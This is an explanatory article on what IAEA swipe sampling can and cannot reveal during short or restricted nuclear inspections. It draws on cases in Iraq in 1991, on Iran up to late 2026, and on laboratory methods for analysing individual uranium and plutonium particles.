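# What environmental sampling can and cannot reveal on short or restricted inspections

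## What swipe samples are for and why short visits matter

Environmental sampling is the collection of dust, soil, water or vegetation to look for traces of nuclear material or activity. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear programs, does it mainly with swipe samples. An inspector wipes a surface with a clean cotton cloth, about ten centimeters on a side, and seals it in a bag for a laboratory, where analysts search the dust for uranium and plutonium. Their instruments can detect less than a trillionth of a gram of either (Dixit 2016, *Swipe check*). The IAEA has used the method as a regular inspection measure since 1996. Some dust usually remains in a building even after equipment and papers are removed, which can take as little as a day. In Iran, the agency has relied on swipes at places where its inspectors came late, stayed briefly or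 worked under the host's close control.

### Isotopes, conversion and enrichment

Uranium has several isotopes, which behave alike chemically but have different masses, shown by the number in their names. Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235, with a trace of uranium-234. Only uranium-235 can sustain a chain reaction, in which each splitting nucleus releases enough neutrons to split others. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5% uranium-235. A nuclear explosion needs at least 20%, and an effective weapon needs much more. Inspectors therefore classify uranium by its uranium-235 content: depleted (below the natural level), natural (about 0.7%), low-enriched (above the natural level but under 20%) and high-enriched (20% or more).

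Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium. Chemical methods cannot separate the two main isotopes, so a plant must use the slight difference in their weight, and most ways of doing this require a gas. Conversion plants therefore turn uranium into uranium hexafluoride, which is solid at room temperature and becomes a gas at about 57°C. Centrifuges then spin the gas at high speed, each one separating the isotopes a little and passing the gas on. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Environmental Monitoring for Nuclear Safeguards* (1995), a study for the US Congress, put the number of centrifuge stages at fewer than 20 for low-enriched uranium and about 60 for high-enriched. Every stage has one outlet for slightly enriched gas and another for slightly depleted gas, so a working plant contains uranium at many enrichment levels at once.

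Plutonium, the other bomb material, is almost entirely man-made. It forms in a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs a neutron, and a chemical plant must then separate it from the used fuel, a step called reprocessing.

All of these processes leak some material. Fluids under pressure seep past the seals of pumps and valves. Moving solid material creates particles fine enough to pass through good ventilation filters, and occasionally a fault or mistake releases much more. Escaping uranium hexafluoride reacts with moisture in the air to form solid uranyl fluoride, which drifts and settles as dust. Each particle keeps the isotopic composition that the gas had where it leaked. Dust from one plant can therefore range from depleted uranium up to the highest enrichment the plant ever reached. High-enriched particles in a plant that supposedly makes only reactor fuel are strong evidence that it once made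 something else.

Particles of natural composition are harder to interpret because uranium is everywhere. The concrete in one Iraqi building contained 25 parts per million of uranium, close to the concentration in minable ore. An isotope mix or chemical form that does not occur in nature reveals human activity. Specialists call such material anthropogenic uranium. Its presence proves that nuclear activity took place somewhere, but the Office of Technology Assessment noted that the activity was not necessarily near the place where an inspector finds the material.

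### What safeguards check

Safeguards are the inspections and accounting the IAEA uses to check that a state has declared its nuclear material and keeps it in peaceful use. The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists three objectives for a state with a comprehensive agreement, the usual kind for countries that have renounced nuclear weapons. The objectives are to detect diversion of declared material, undeclared production or processing at declared facilities, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country.

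Inspectors pursue the first objective through accounting. Operators report what they hold, and inspectors count, weigh and measure it, using seals and cameras to cover the time between visits. The IAEA (1996) took about 25 kilograms of high-enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as the amount needed for a first nuclear explosive. A plutonium particle a thousandth of a millimeter across, which a swipe sample can pick up, weighs a few trillionths of a gram, so the two methods deal with quantities that differ by a factor of more than a thousand trillion. They also serve different purposes. Accounting can confirm that 25 kilograms are still in the store, but it cannot check a workshop that the state never mentioned, because there is no reported material there to measure.

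Inspectors call the first matter the correctness of a declaration and the second its completeness. Before 1991 the IAEA checked correctness thoroughly and completeness hardly at all. Its inspectors had no regular access even to buildings next to the ones they visited, and the IAEA assumed that national intelligence services would find any secret plants. The IAEA had the right to demand a special inspection elsewhere. By 1992 it had never done so, according to *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (Davis and Kay, 1992), an account by two members of the inspection teams in Iraq.

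Swipe samples help check both the correctness and the completeness of a state's declarations, as Wagman notes in *Life cycle of a sample*, but they are especially useful for checking completeness. Dixit describes their purpose as verifying the absence of undeclared material, which is a demanding standard. A particle that fits no declaration raises a specific question for the state to answer, but a clean swipe shows only that one patch of one surface had nothing detectable on it that day. Confidence that undeclared material is absent therefore requires many well-chosen samples and other information. The IAEA promises "credible assurances" and rules out absolute ones.

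### Iraq in 1991

Swipe sampling came out of the IAEA's failure to detect Iraq's secret enrichment work. Through the 1980s the agency inspected Iraq's Tuwaitha research center twice a year and verified the declared material there. The declared facilities took up little more than a quarter of the site. On the rest of it, and elsewhere in the country, Iraq was developing ways to enrich uranium for a bomb. According to a later IAEA article, the first known breach of a safeguards agreement came through clandestine plants rather than theft from the declared stock.

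After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up the program and sent the IAEA to find it. The first team reached Tuwaitha in May 1991. Thorne, who led a later team, recalled in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (1992) that every important building had taken a direct hit. Iraqi crews had stripped out the equipment. Some buildings showed signs of further damage after the bombing, with debris from elsewhere spread to cover traces, and records had been burned inside and outside.

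According to Thorne, some normal verification was still possible after the bombing, though later summaries usually say otherwise. Half the team did something like ordinary accounting and, with Iraqi help, quickly located most of the declared nuclear material, including irradiated reactor fuel that Iraq had buried in farmland during the air raids. The other half searched the suspect buildings and found no positive evidence of what had gone on there. Accounting could not help with empty, damaged buildings that had no inventory, so inspectors began to wipe surfaces and collect soil, plants, water and rubble for evidence.

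Eight inspections in Iraq in 1991 produced nearly 900 samples, according to *Dans les coulisses*, by Donohue and Zeisler, two of the chemists who analyzed them. The samples ranged from dust to uranium solutions and pieces of steel. Some contained uranium that matched nothing Iraq had declared, and some of that uranium had much less uranium-235 than the roughly 0.3% left in waste from commercial enrichment plants. That pointed to electromagnetic separation, a method that the United States had used for the Hiroshima bomb and then abandoned as wasteful. Its machines, called calutrons, bend a beam of uranium ions in a magnetic field so that the lighter ions follow a tighter curve. Iraq admitted to the program in July 1991. When inspectors recovered buried calutron parts, the chemists scraped graphite from them with a razor blade and measured uranium-235 contents from 0.06% to 6.84%. Because these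 measurements came from the machinery itself, they don't show how well dust alone would have worked as evidence.

Accounts differ somewhat on how much credit the swipes deserve. The Office of Technology Assessment gave the analyses a key part in demolishing Iraq's cover stories. A former IAEA official, interviewed for *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an oral history from the US government laboratory PNNL, said they played an important but limited role, showing nuclear material at places where Iraq had denied any and linking dug-up equipment to the buildings it had come from. The official's judgment fits the sequence of events better. A defector had described a huge electromagnetic project, aerial photographs showed Iraqi crews moving large metal discs, and the wrecked plant at Tarmiya had a far larger electricity supply than its declared purpose required. Sampling gave the inspectors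 physical proof that enrichment had taken place, but they learned its scale mostly by other means.

### From Iraq to a regular measure

Swipe sampling succeeded in Iraq, but that did not make it part of safeguards. The inspectors there worked under a Security Council resolution that gave them powers no ordinary safeguards agreement grants, and the IAEA's Board of Governors, its main policy-making body, insisted that their work was disarmament and separate from safeguards. In a second case, inspectors checking North Korea's first declaration asked permission to take swipes, and North Korea agreed. The samples contained plutonium whose isotopic composition matched no declared stock, along with signs that North Korea had separated plutonium on three occasions, but it had declared only one.

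Between 1993 and 1996 the IAEA ran field trials with about a dozen member states, at and around plants whose activities it already knew, to test whether samples would correctly reveal those activities. In most cases they did. Nuclear operators still objected. One industry paper called the method unacceptable for routine use because a single sample might not be representative and cross-contamination (the transfer of particles from one place to another by people or equipment) could produce false alarms. The IAEA replied that it would draw conclusions only from multiple samples, leave duplicates with the operator and follow strict handling procedures.

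In June 1995 the IAEA's head, Hans Blix, told the Board that existing agreements allowed sampling wherever inspectors had access. The Board took note, which in practice meant consent. Inspectors took the first baseline samples in February 1996, and by mid-November they had covered more than 400 sampling points in over 20 countries. They started with enrichment plants and hot cells, the shielded rooms where operators handle highly radioactive material. The IAEA preferred swipes to soil and water samples for practical reasons. The IAEA Bulletin's *Key Tools for Nuclear Inspections* (2002) lists several: a cloth is small, it can be almost free of uranium before use, an inspector can take several swipes from one spot, and indoor dust is far less diluted than soil some distance away.

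*The IAEA Environmental Sampling Programme* (Cooley, Kuhn and Donohue, 1997) describes routine sampling, in which a first round of samples establishes a facility's normal nuclear signature and inspectors compare later rounds with that baseline and with what the operator has declared. At a suspected secret site, where the method's use is most contested, inspectors have no baseline against which to judge the particles they find, and they may get only one visit, years after the event.

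### Four limits on a visit

In difficult inspections, inspectors often have little time, cannot move freely, arrive late, or reach a site after the host has cleaned it up. Iraq imposed all four limits within a few weeks in 1991.

Time was the mildest constraint in Iraq. Davis and Kay report that teams had 25 to 45 people and that exhaustion and Iraqi obstruction effectively limited them to two weeks. Sampling helps when time is short because most of the work happens after the visit. Wiping a surface takes simple equipment and a few days' training, and a laboratory can study the cloth for as long as it likes, or store part of it for better instruments. But inspectors in Iraq used the first results to decide where to sample next, whereas a team that gets only one short visit has to choose its surfaces before it has any results.

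Restrictions on movement do more damage. On 23 June 1991 Iraqi guards kept inspectors out of a military compound near Baghdad, where they photographed crated equipment through the fence and heard heavy machinery start up. When the guards let them in three days later, the compound was empty. If a host closes only particular rooms, dust samples can still help somewhat, because people, tools and air currents carry particles into corridors and neighboring spaces. The Office of Technology Assessment considered sampling such common areas good enough to detect work done next door. Inspectors lose this advantage if the host shuts them out of the whole building.

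Delay harms some kinds of evidence much more than others. Trucks emptied the compound within three days, but a uranium particle that stays in place will still show its isotopic composition decades later, because uranium decays over hundreds of millions of years or longer. In Iran, as of 19 November 2026, the IAEA had had no access to the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed some seventeen months earlier, in June 2025 (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that nuclear facilities there were attacked again in the war that began on 28 February 2026. Anyone who samples those sites will face rubble, as the inspectors did at Tuwaitha.

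The IAEA calls cleaning, demolition or earth-moving that removes evidence "sanitization." Ordinary cleaning worries its scientists least. Stephan Vogt, then head of the IAEA's environmental sample laboratory, compared a nuclear facility to a kitchen where, however hard one scrubs, "a speck of material dust always remains." His comparison assumes that the building is still standing. In Iraq, crews bulldozed rubble from neighboring buildings into several structures at Tuwaitha, and by the time the second team came in June, the physics building was gone.

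### When a sample can replace time on site

A sample can make up for a short or restricted visit only if the activity left a lasting trace on a surface that inspectors can reach. The activity may leave no trace, the trace may not last, or inspectors may be unable to reach the surface.

Some work leaves no nuclear trace. The best evidence that Iraq was designing a weapon came from offices in central Baghdad, where a team in September 1991 seized reports on calculations for an implosion device, which uses explosives to squeeze the nuclear core. Iraqi forces then held the team in a parking lot for days to get the papers back. Swipes from the desks could not have replaced those documents. Sampling would also miss a finished reprocessing plant that has never run. In other cases a trace exists but inspectors cannot reach it, because it is under fill, behind a locked door or in soil that has been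 trucked away.

Meeting the condition does not settle a case either. During the inspections in Iraq, a scientist from a US national laboratory apparently brought particles from home and left them at several sites, where colleagues unknowingly collected them with the samples. The Office of Technology Assessment expected that sampling would seldom yield a "smoking gun" and would usually need support from other evidence.

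The main Iranian sites differ in how well they meet the condition.

| Site | Alleged activity | Year sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Kalaye Electric, Tehran | Testing centrifuges with uranium | 2003 |
| Lavisan-Shian, Tehran | Military nuclear research | 2004 |
| Parchin | High-explosive tests for weapon development | 2005 and 2015 |
| Turquzabad, Tehran | Storing nuclear material and equipment | 2019 |
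| Varamin | Small-scale uranium processing | 2020 |
| Marivan | Explosive tests for weapon development | 2020 |

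## Getting access and taking the swipes

Inspectors could sample the Iranian sites in that table only after Iran had let them in. The legal basis of a visit affects how much warning the host gets, which rooms inspectors may enter and whether they may take swipes. Their rights come from a country's comprehensive safeguards agreement and, in many countries, from an Additional Protocol, which is based on a 1997 model text and lets inspectors go to more places.

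### Rights of access

During routine inspections, which take place under the comprehensive agreement, inspectors may examine a plant's records and go to its "strategic points," which the IAEA selects from the plant's design as the best places to measure or watch nuclear material. Some routine inspections may come without notice, according to IAEA guidance for states. Since 1995 inspectors have been able to take swipes wherever they have access, so a host has no ground for refusing swipes at a strategic point, though it can still keep inspectors out of the building next door.

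If the IAEA thinks a state's information is inadequate, it can ask for a special inspection, which may extend to other places. The two sides must then consult, and the state has to agree to the additional access. According to the IAEA's guidance, such inspections have been rare.

Complementary access, the short-notice access provided by an Additional Protocol, goes further. The model text, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), requires at least 24 hours' written notice stating the reasons for the visit and the planned activities. When inspectors are already on a nuclear site for an inspection or a design check, they need give only two hours' notice to visit any other place on that site, or less in exceptional circumstances. An operator can lock a cupboard or mop a floor in two hours but can hardly strip out a ventilation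 system. With a day's notice, the operator has enough time to drive the equipment away.

The delay is often much longer than the notice period. When the IAEA has a question about a place, it must first give the state a chance to explain, unless waiting would defeat the purpose of the visit. A state can also refuse access. The IAEA first asked for access to Marivan in 2019, and its inspectors arrived in August 2020 (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, 2025).

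Under the protocol, inspectors on a declared nuclear site may look around, use radiation detectors and take samples during the same visit. The IAEA can also name any other location in the country, which is where it would expect to find a secret workshop, but there inspectors may at first only collect environmental samples. They may make visual observations and use detectors only if the laboratory results leave the question open. This order limits how much a state must show because of a suspicion, but it also gives the state weeks or months between the first swipes and a proper look around. If the state is "unable" to give access to such a location, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA at an adjacent location or by other means, an alternative it does not have on a declared site.

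Complementary access accounted for 183 of the IAEA's 3,011 field verifications worldwide in 2018, or about 6%, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*. Iran signed an Additional Protocol in 2003 but never ratified it. It applied the protocol voluntarily until 2006 and again from 2016 to February 2021. The visits to Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan took place during the second period.

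### What the host may restrict

During complementary access, a state may ask for managed access, which lets it limit what inspectors see or touch. It may do so to keep weapon-related knowledge from spreading, to meet safety and security rules, or to protect commercial secrets. The IAEA's example is a route through a building that avoids dangerous areas but still lets inspectors understand what the building is for.

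Under the protocol's article on managed access, the arrangements may not stop inspectors from doing what is necessary to give credible assurance that a place has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. The article does not mention sampling, but a complete ban on swipes would be hard to reconcile with it wherever the IAEA considers sampling necessary. Hosts do have a legitimate interest in limiting sampling because, as the Office of Technology Assessment pointed out, dust can reveal commercially valuable details such as the operating conditions of an enrichment plant. A host could therefore reasonably ask inspectors to swipe the casing of a machine and leave its inner parts alone. If the host refuses sampling during the visit, no one on site can settle the dispute, and inspectors can only record the refusal and report it.

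Voluntary visits have no such limit. A state may offer access to any place, and the IAEA must make a reasonable effort to accept. Because the state has no duty to open the place, it can set the terms, including whether anyone takes swipes and who takes them. The IAEA can reject the terms, but then it may get no access. It has still pressed for such visits. In September 2005 it told its Board that Iran's transparency should go beyond the formal requirements of both agreements because of Iran's long record of concealment.

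| Kind of visit | Notice | Where inspectors may go | Swipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine inspection | Varies; some come unannounced | Agreed strategic points | Yes |
| Special inspection | After consultation | Additional places, with the state's agreement | Yes |
| Complementary access on a declared site | 24 hours, or 2 hours during another visit | Any place on the site | Yes |
| Complementary access for sampling elsewhere | 24 hours | Any location the IAEA names, or one nearby if the state cannot open it | Yes, before other activities |
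| Voluntary visit | By agreement | Wherever the host offers | Only if the host agrees |

### Planning and taking a sample

Inspectors choose their targets before they travel. For outdoor sampling, the Office of Technology Assessment advised them to consider the suspected activity, the terrain, the vegetation and the weather. Intensive sampling upwind of a plant is mostly wasted where the wind nearly always blows the same way. Satellite images show where buildings stood and when they changed. The IAEA asked to visit Lavisan-Shian in 2004 after the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, published images of the site's demolition. Images of Turquzabad showed containers coming and going between 2010 and 2018. Documents can narrow the search further. According to Albright and colleagues, the IAEA has a full copy of the archive of Iran's former weapons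 program.

A plan loses much of its value if the host has read it. Albright and colleagues also report that the IAEA found Iran had obtained confidential agency documents, including questions that inspectors meant to ask on upcoming visits.

Inspectors normally work in pairs when taking swipes. One handles the cloth and touches the surface, while the other opens the bags, writes the labels and keeps notes, so that the person touching the surface never handles the clean packaging. Before they start, they swipe their own clothing. If that cloth carries uranium, analysts know that similar particles on the other cloths may have come in with the team. Such contamination has occurred in Iraq, where an American scientist left particles from his home laboratory around the country.

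The sampling kit is designed to prevent the same problem. Staff pack it in a clean room, a laboratory with filtered air, and inspectors open it only at the spot they are about to sample. According to Dixit, it contains two pairs of latex gloves, six to ten cotton swipes, zip-lock bags for the used cloths and an outer bag that stays sealed until it reaches the IAEA. Using a fresh cloth for each swipe also avoids a risk of soil sampling, where a dirty trowel can carry particles from one hole to the next.

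Inspectors usually wipe each place several times. The duplicates let laboratories repeat a measurement or use a different method, and the IAEA keeps some material in an archive. Duplicates can differ because the first cloth picks up much of the loose dust, and a single particle can end up on only one cloth. Finding an unusual particle on one cloth but not on its duplicate therefore does not by itself show that the particle came from contamination.

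From then on the evidence depends on the chain of custody, the record of who held a sample at every stage. The sealed bags go to the IAEA's laboratories at Seibersdorf, near Vienna. They must first pass through the host country's customs, and the IAEA's guidance asks states to make sure that nobody tampers with the packaging. At Seibersdorf, the agency gives each sample a new number so that outside analysts do not know which country or plant it came from, as Cooley and colleagues describe. This keeps a country's results confidential and prevents analysts' opinions of that country from influencing their measurements. The IAEA says its network now has 24 partner laboratories in 11 countries.

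Inspectors do not always take the swipes themselves. At Parchin in 2015, Iranian technicians took them while the IAEA monitored remotely. With good cameras, an inspector elsewhere can check that a technician opens a sealed IAEA kit, wipes the agreed spot and seals the bag. If the seal is intact when the bag reaches Vienna, that is good evidence that nobody opened it on the way. Cameras and seals cannot show whether someone cleaned or repainted the spot the week before, or how firmly the technician pressed. A remote observer also cannot notice a dusty pipe just outside the camera's view and decide to have it swiped too. Remote sampling can therefore protect the sample almost as well as ordinary sampling, but it leaves inspectors considerably less able to choose what to wipe.

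### Which surfaces to choose

A team with an hour in a building should go to places where dust collects and cleaners seldom reach. Ventilation ducts and filters are often the best, because air from many rooms passes through them and a filter retains most of what it catches. The IAEA used the same principle in Iraq, where it collected dust from car engine air filters. But dust from a shared duct may show that someone handled uranium in the building but not in which room.

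Dust settles on ledges, the tops of door frames and the upper sides of pipes, which people tend to overlook until after they have washed the floors and walls. Cracks and floor joints hold particles that a mop pushes in and cannot pull out. Cleaning water carries particles into drains, where some stay in the bends and sediment.

Old equipment is valuable to sample because it was closest to the work. A particle inside a pump or on a gas cylinder can link uranium to a particular process, which a particle on a corridor floor rarely can. Iran's handling of equipment from Varamin shows how contaminated such items can be. Albright and colleagues report that when Iran closed the site in 2003 and 2004, it sorted the equipment partly by contamination level and shipped it out in containers. The shipments also removed many of the surfaces that inspectors would most have wanted to swipe.

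If inspectors can't enter a building, they can sample outside it. The Office of Technology Assessment mentioned wiping window ledges, signs and shiny leaves, and picking pine needles, whose sticky coating holds particles. Plants accumulate material over weeks or years, which helps a team that arrives late. Outdoor dust is much more diluted, though, and rain washes some of it away.

All of this assumes the inspectors choose which rooms to swipe. Suppose a building has 20 rooms and only two contain detectable dust. Inspectors who pick five rooms at random have a 45% chance of including at least one of the two, and picking ten raises the chance to 76%. If the host picks the rooms and knows which two to avoid, the chance falls to zero, however many swipes the team takes in the others. In practice some dust spreads to neighboring rooms, so the host's advantage is seldom complete. Even so, a clean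 result from rooms the host chose is weak evidence that the rest of the building is clean. A suspicious particle found in those rooms is still informative, because the host had reason to steer the team away from it.

The IAEA believes that Iran carried out explosive tests at Marivan in 2003. Inspectors visited the outdoor test area and a support area in August 2020 and took samples that contained processed uranium. Albright and colleagues recount that the inspectors could not enter the control bunker at the test area, and that Iran later demolished it. Dust from 2003 would have had a better chance of surviving inside the bunker, sheltered from wind and rain, than on open ground. People coming in from the test area could have carried particles inside, and wiring or instrument mounts might have shown what the tests were measuring. The bunker may also have held no uranium. Inspectors cannot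 determine that from swipes taken elsewhere on the site, and since the demolition they can't return to check.

### Iran since June 2025

Since the bombing of June 2025, inspectors have not made even a restricted visit to the damaged sites in Iran. Murphy reports that the only inspections in the country in the quarter before the IAEA Board's November 2026 meeting were at the undamaged Bushehr nuclear power plant, from 12 to 15 September.

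The Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant is an even harder case because no inspector has ever seen it. Iran declared the plant to the IAEA on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency told its members on 13 November 2026 that it did not know the plant's exact location, its status or whether it contained nuclear material. Diplomats have said they believe the plant is in a tunnel network at Isfahan, which was one of the bombing targets.

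A visit on 13 June could have provided a baseline. If the plant had not yet received any uranium, the swipes would have been clean, and inspectors could have attributed any enriched particles found later to work done after the visit. That opportunity has probably gone. Without the plant's location, the IAEA cannot choose which building to visit or which surfaces to swipe.

In any case, inspectors could not use swipes to determine how much of Iran's highly enriched uranium remains, which is the IAEA's most urgent question. Before the strikes, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, close to weapons grade. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, has said this could be enough for as many as ten bombs. The agency would normally verify such material every month, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Swipes from the Isfahan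 tunnels, where Grossi believes much of it was stored, might show that 60% uranium had been there, but inspectors would have to count and measure the containers to find out how much is left.

The IAEA calls its lack of information "a matter of serious proliferation concern" and says its inspectors can return at short notice. The United States, Britain, France and Germany cite Grossi as saying that no technical obstacle prevents access to the bombed sites.

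Iran presents this as a security issue. In November 2026 it told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the US president was publicly threatening further attacks on its nuclear facilities, according to the Associated Press. It also complained that the United States was offering up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear program, and stressed that the IAEA must keep what it learns confidential. Iran's ambassador to the agency said that blaming Iran for the interruption reversed cause and effect, according to Iranian state broadcaster PressTV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

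The worry about confidentiality is serious, because an inspection would establish what had survived the bombing and where, which would help someone planning another attack. The standard safeguards agreement also provides for emergencies. If a state concludes that unusual circumstances require lengthy limits on access, it and the IAEA must promptly make arrangements that let the agency do its work within those limits. The IAEA's guidance mentions natural disasters and nuclear accidents, and bombing seems at least as good a reason. On that reading, Iran had a fair case in August 2026 when it asked for an agreed procedure for inspecting damaged sites in wartime, as PressTV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026) reports. Its case was much weaker in November, when it declined even to discuss monitoring, because the agreement calls for arrangements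 to be made promptly.

Iran's conditions have also changed. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran* reports that in June 2026 Grossi took the view that an interim deal between the United States and Iran required access for inspectors, but that Tehran insisted key sites would remain closed until a final deal. *Iran demands IAEA condemn US and Israeli strikes before inspections* (Benari, 2026) reports that on 29 November Mohammad Eslami, who heads Iran's atomic energy organization, added a demand that the IAEA first condemn the strikes. It also reports that the Board had referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September for failing to help trace the origin of uranium particles that inspectors had found at undeclared sites years earlier.

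### Sampling away from a site

Inspectors who cannot enter a site might still look for material that escapes from it. In wide-area environmental sampling, they would collect samples at many points across a region to check for undeclared nuclear work there.

The Additional Protocol provides for the wide-area method, but the IAEA may not ask for access to use it until its Board has approved the method and the procedures for it. There is no public sign that the Board has done so. Once it has, a state must give access to the locations the IAEA chooses or make every reasonable effort to offer alternatives. Iran no longer applies the protocol, so approval would not by itself give the IAEA access to any location there.

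Water is the easier medium because a river carries material from a large area past a single point, its sediment preserves a record over time, and inspectors can follow a positive result upstream. In the mid-1990s the IAEA used its special powers in Iraq to sample water, sediment, plants and animals at 50 river stations every two years. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that this gave a high probability of detecting any significant plutonium production. However, a small secret plant can keep its liquid waste inside, and in dry country, which includes much of Iran, there may be too little rain to wash fallen dust into the rivers.

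Air sampling needs far more equipment. Some nuclear work releases material only in short puffs, for example when operators open a reactor or chop up used fuel, and the wind may carry a puff between two stations without reaching either. The stations have to be close together, staff have to visit them often, and laboratories have to screen every filter. After a detection, analysts still need weather records and models of air movement to estimate where the material came from. The IAEA decided against air monitoring stations even in Iraq because of the cost. Instruments have improved since these judgments were made in 1995, but they still cannot detect a puff that doesn't reach a station.

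The method is also poorly suited to the plant at Isfahan. A reprocessing plant gives off gases that are hard to trap and can travel a long way. A centrifuge plant mostly releases small amounts of uranium, and the Office of Technology Assessment thought that a small, well-built one with high-efficiency filters could be quite difficult to detect. If the Isfahan plant has never operated, it has released nothing, and uranium in sealed containers gives off no dust. The bombing may have scattered uranium from plants that Iran had declared, so an enriched particle collected downwind would not necessarily indicate a secret plant. The IAEA would also still need Iran's permission to put sampling stations near the site.

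## How laboratories identify a single particle

When a swipe reaches Seibersdorf, staff give it its anonymous code and screen it for radioactivity, as Wagman describes. A cloth from a hot cell can carry enough radioactive material to endanger the people handling it or contaminate a clean room where analysts look for trillionths of a gram. Screening also gives a rough idea of what is on the cloth, which helps the IAEA decide where to send it.

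Most samples then leave Seibersdorf. *The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) and the Need to Expand* (Balsley, Humphrey and Baude, 2024) reports that the agency's laboratory there can handle at most 20% of all samples. The number of environmental samples doubled in a decade, from about 300 to 600 a year, while the partner network hardly grew. As a result, the average sample took a month longer to process than in 2019. Qualifying another laboratory usually takes two to five years, so the IAEA cannot quickly add capacity after a crisis.

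By mid-2025 the network had 26 qualified laboratories, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Some are in the United States, Russia and China. When a result is politically sensitive, the IAEA can have duplicate samples measured in countries that would not normally trust each other's findings.

### Bulk analysis and particle analysis

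Bulk analysis measures the average content of a whole sample. Analysts traditionally burn the swipe cloth to ash in a furnace, dissolve the ash in acid, separate the uranium and plutonium chemically and then measure their isotopes. This can take up to 30 days, according to *Quick detection of uranium isotopes helps safeguard nuclear materials* (2021), an account of research at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. To avoid the furnace step, the Oak Ridge chemists pressed a small probe onto the swipe, washed uranium off with acid and sent the liquid straight to the instrument that measures the isotopes. They detected as little as 50 picograms (trillionths of a gram) of uranium.

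In particle analysis, the laboratory leaves the particles intact, finds those that contain uranium or plutonium, and measures the isotopes in each. The IAEA's *How Environmental Sampling Helps Verify the Peaceful Use of Nuclear* explains that every swipe gets particle analysis and that a separate laboratory often does bulk analysis in parallel.

The IAEA says bulk analysis is more sensitive, while the Office of Technology Assessment said particle analysis was. Both can be right, because they mean different things by "sensitive". Bulk analysis measures everything on the cloth together, including traces spread too thinly to form a particle that anyone could find, but it can hide one unusual particle among many ordinary ones. For example, 40 milligrams of dust from concrete like that in the Iraqi building, with 25 parts per million of uranium, contains a microgram of natural uranium. Adding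 a 5-picogram particle enriched to 90% would raise the average uranium-235 content only from 0.7200% to 0.7204%. Measurement error could easily conceal that change, but an analyst who found the particle itself would measure 90% enrichment.

For a short inspection at a suspected secret site, particle analysis is therefore usually the more useful of the two, but analysts have to find the particle first.

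### Finding the particle and measuring its isotopes

Laboratories measure a particle's isotopes with a mass spectrometer. It gives atoms an electric charge and separates them by mass in a magnetic field, as Iraq's calutrons did on a larger scale, and detectors count the atoms of each mass. The two main techniques for particles differ in how they find a particle and charge its atoms.

Fission-track thermal ionization mass spectrometry uses a nuclear reactor to help find uranium particles. Analysts fix the dust in a thin film against a sheet of plastic and expose it to neutrons. Some uranium-235 nuclei split, and their fragments damage the plastic. A chemical bath makes the damage trails visible under a microscope. A star-shaped cluster of trails shows where a uranium particle lies, and a dense cluster suggests a lot of uranium-235. An analyst then picks up the particle with a fine needle,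 places it on a metal filament and heats it until its atoms evaporate and become charged. Because the search depends on splitting uranium-235, it favors highly enriched particles and may miss small depleted ones.

Large-geometry secondary ion mass spectrometry (LG-SIMS) does not need a reactor. Analysts transfer the dust to a small disc of carbon or silicon and scan it with a beam of oxygen ions, which knocks atoms off the surface. Some of those atoms leave with a charge, and the spectrometer sorts them by mass. The large magnet lets the instrument reject many molecules whose mass is close to that of a uranium isotope without losing most of the uranium. *Latest improvements in isotopic uranium particle analysis* describes the usual two-step routine. An automated scan finds the uranium particles and estimates their enrichment, and analysts then aim a narrower beam at selected particles to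 measure them precisely.

The IAEA received its own LG-SIMS in 2010. Poths, Sangely and Siegmund (2014) report in *Application of LG-SIMS to Uranium Particles Analysis for IAEA Safeguards* that the instrument let analysts measure more particles per sample, find rare ones more easily and measure the scarce isotopes uranium-234 and uranium-236 better. Measuring more particles matters at a site where most of the dust is unremarkable, because the significant particle may be one in thousands.

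The best measurements of particles about a micrometer (a thousandth of a millimeter) across are now very precise. Groopman, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-field multicollector LG-SIMS analysis of mixed U–Pu reference particles*, analyzed manufactured particles that contained uranium enriched to about 5%, along with a little plutonium. From one particle to the next, the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 varied by as little as 0.1%, and the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 by less than 0.3%. These particles were nearly identical and sat on clean silicon. Particles from a dirty floor differ in size, stick to other dust and may not be uniform inside, so inspection results will often be less precise.

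Hydrogen is a persistent problem for LG-SIMS because uranium atoms can leave the surface with a hydrogen atom attached. Uranium-235 with hydrogen has almost the same mass as uranium-236, and uranium-238 with hydrogen has almost the same mass as plutonium-239. Distinguishing uranium-238 with hydrogen from plutonium-239 would require a resolving power above 37,000, roughly ten times what Groopman and colleagues used, and at that setting too few atoms from such a small particle would reach the detector. Analysts instead estimate how much hydrogen is attaching and subtract its effect. Thermal ionization is less affected, because heating the filament probably drives hydrogen off and because uranium and plutonium evaporate at somewhat different temperatures. If a sample contains several particles from one source, a laboratory can check one technique against the other.

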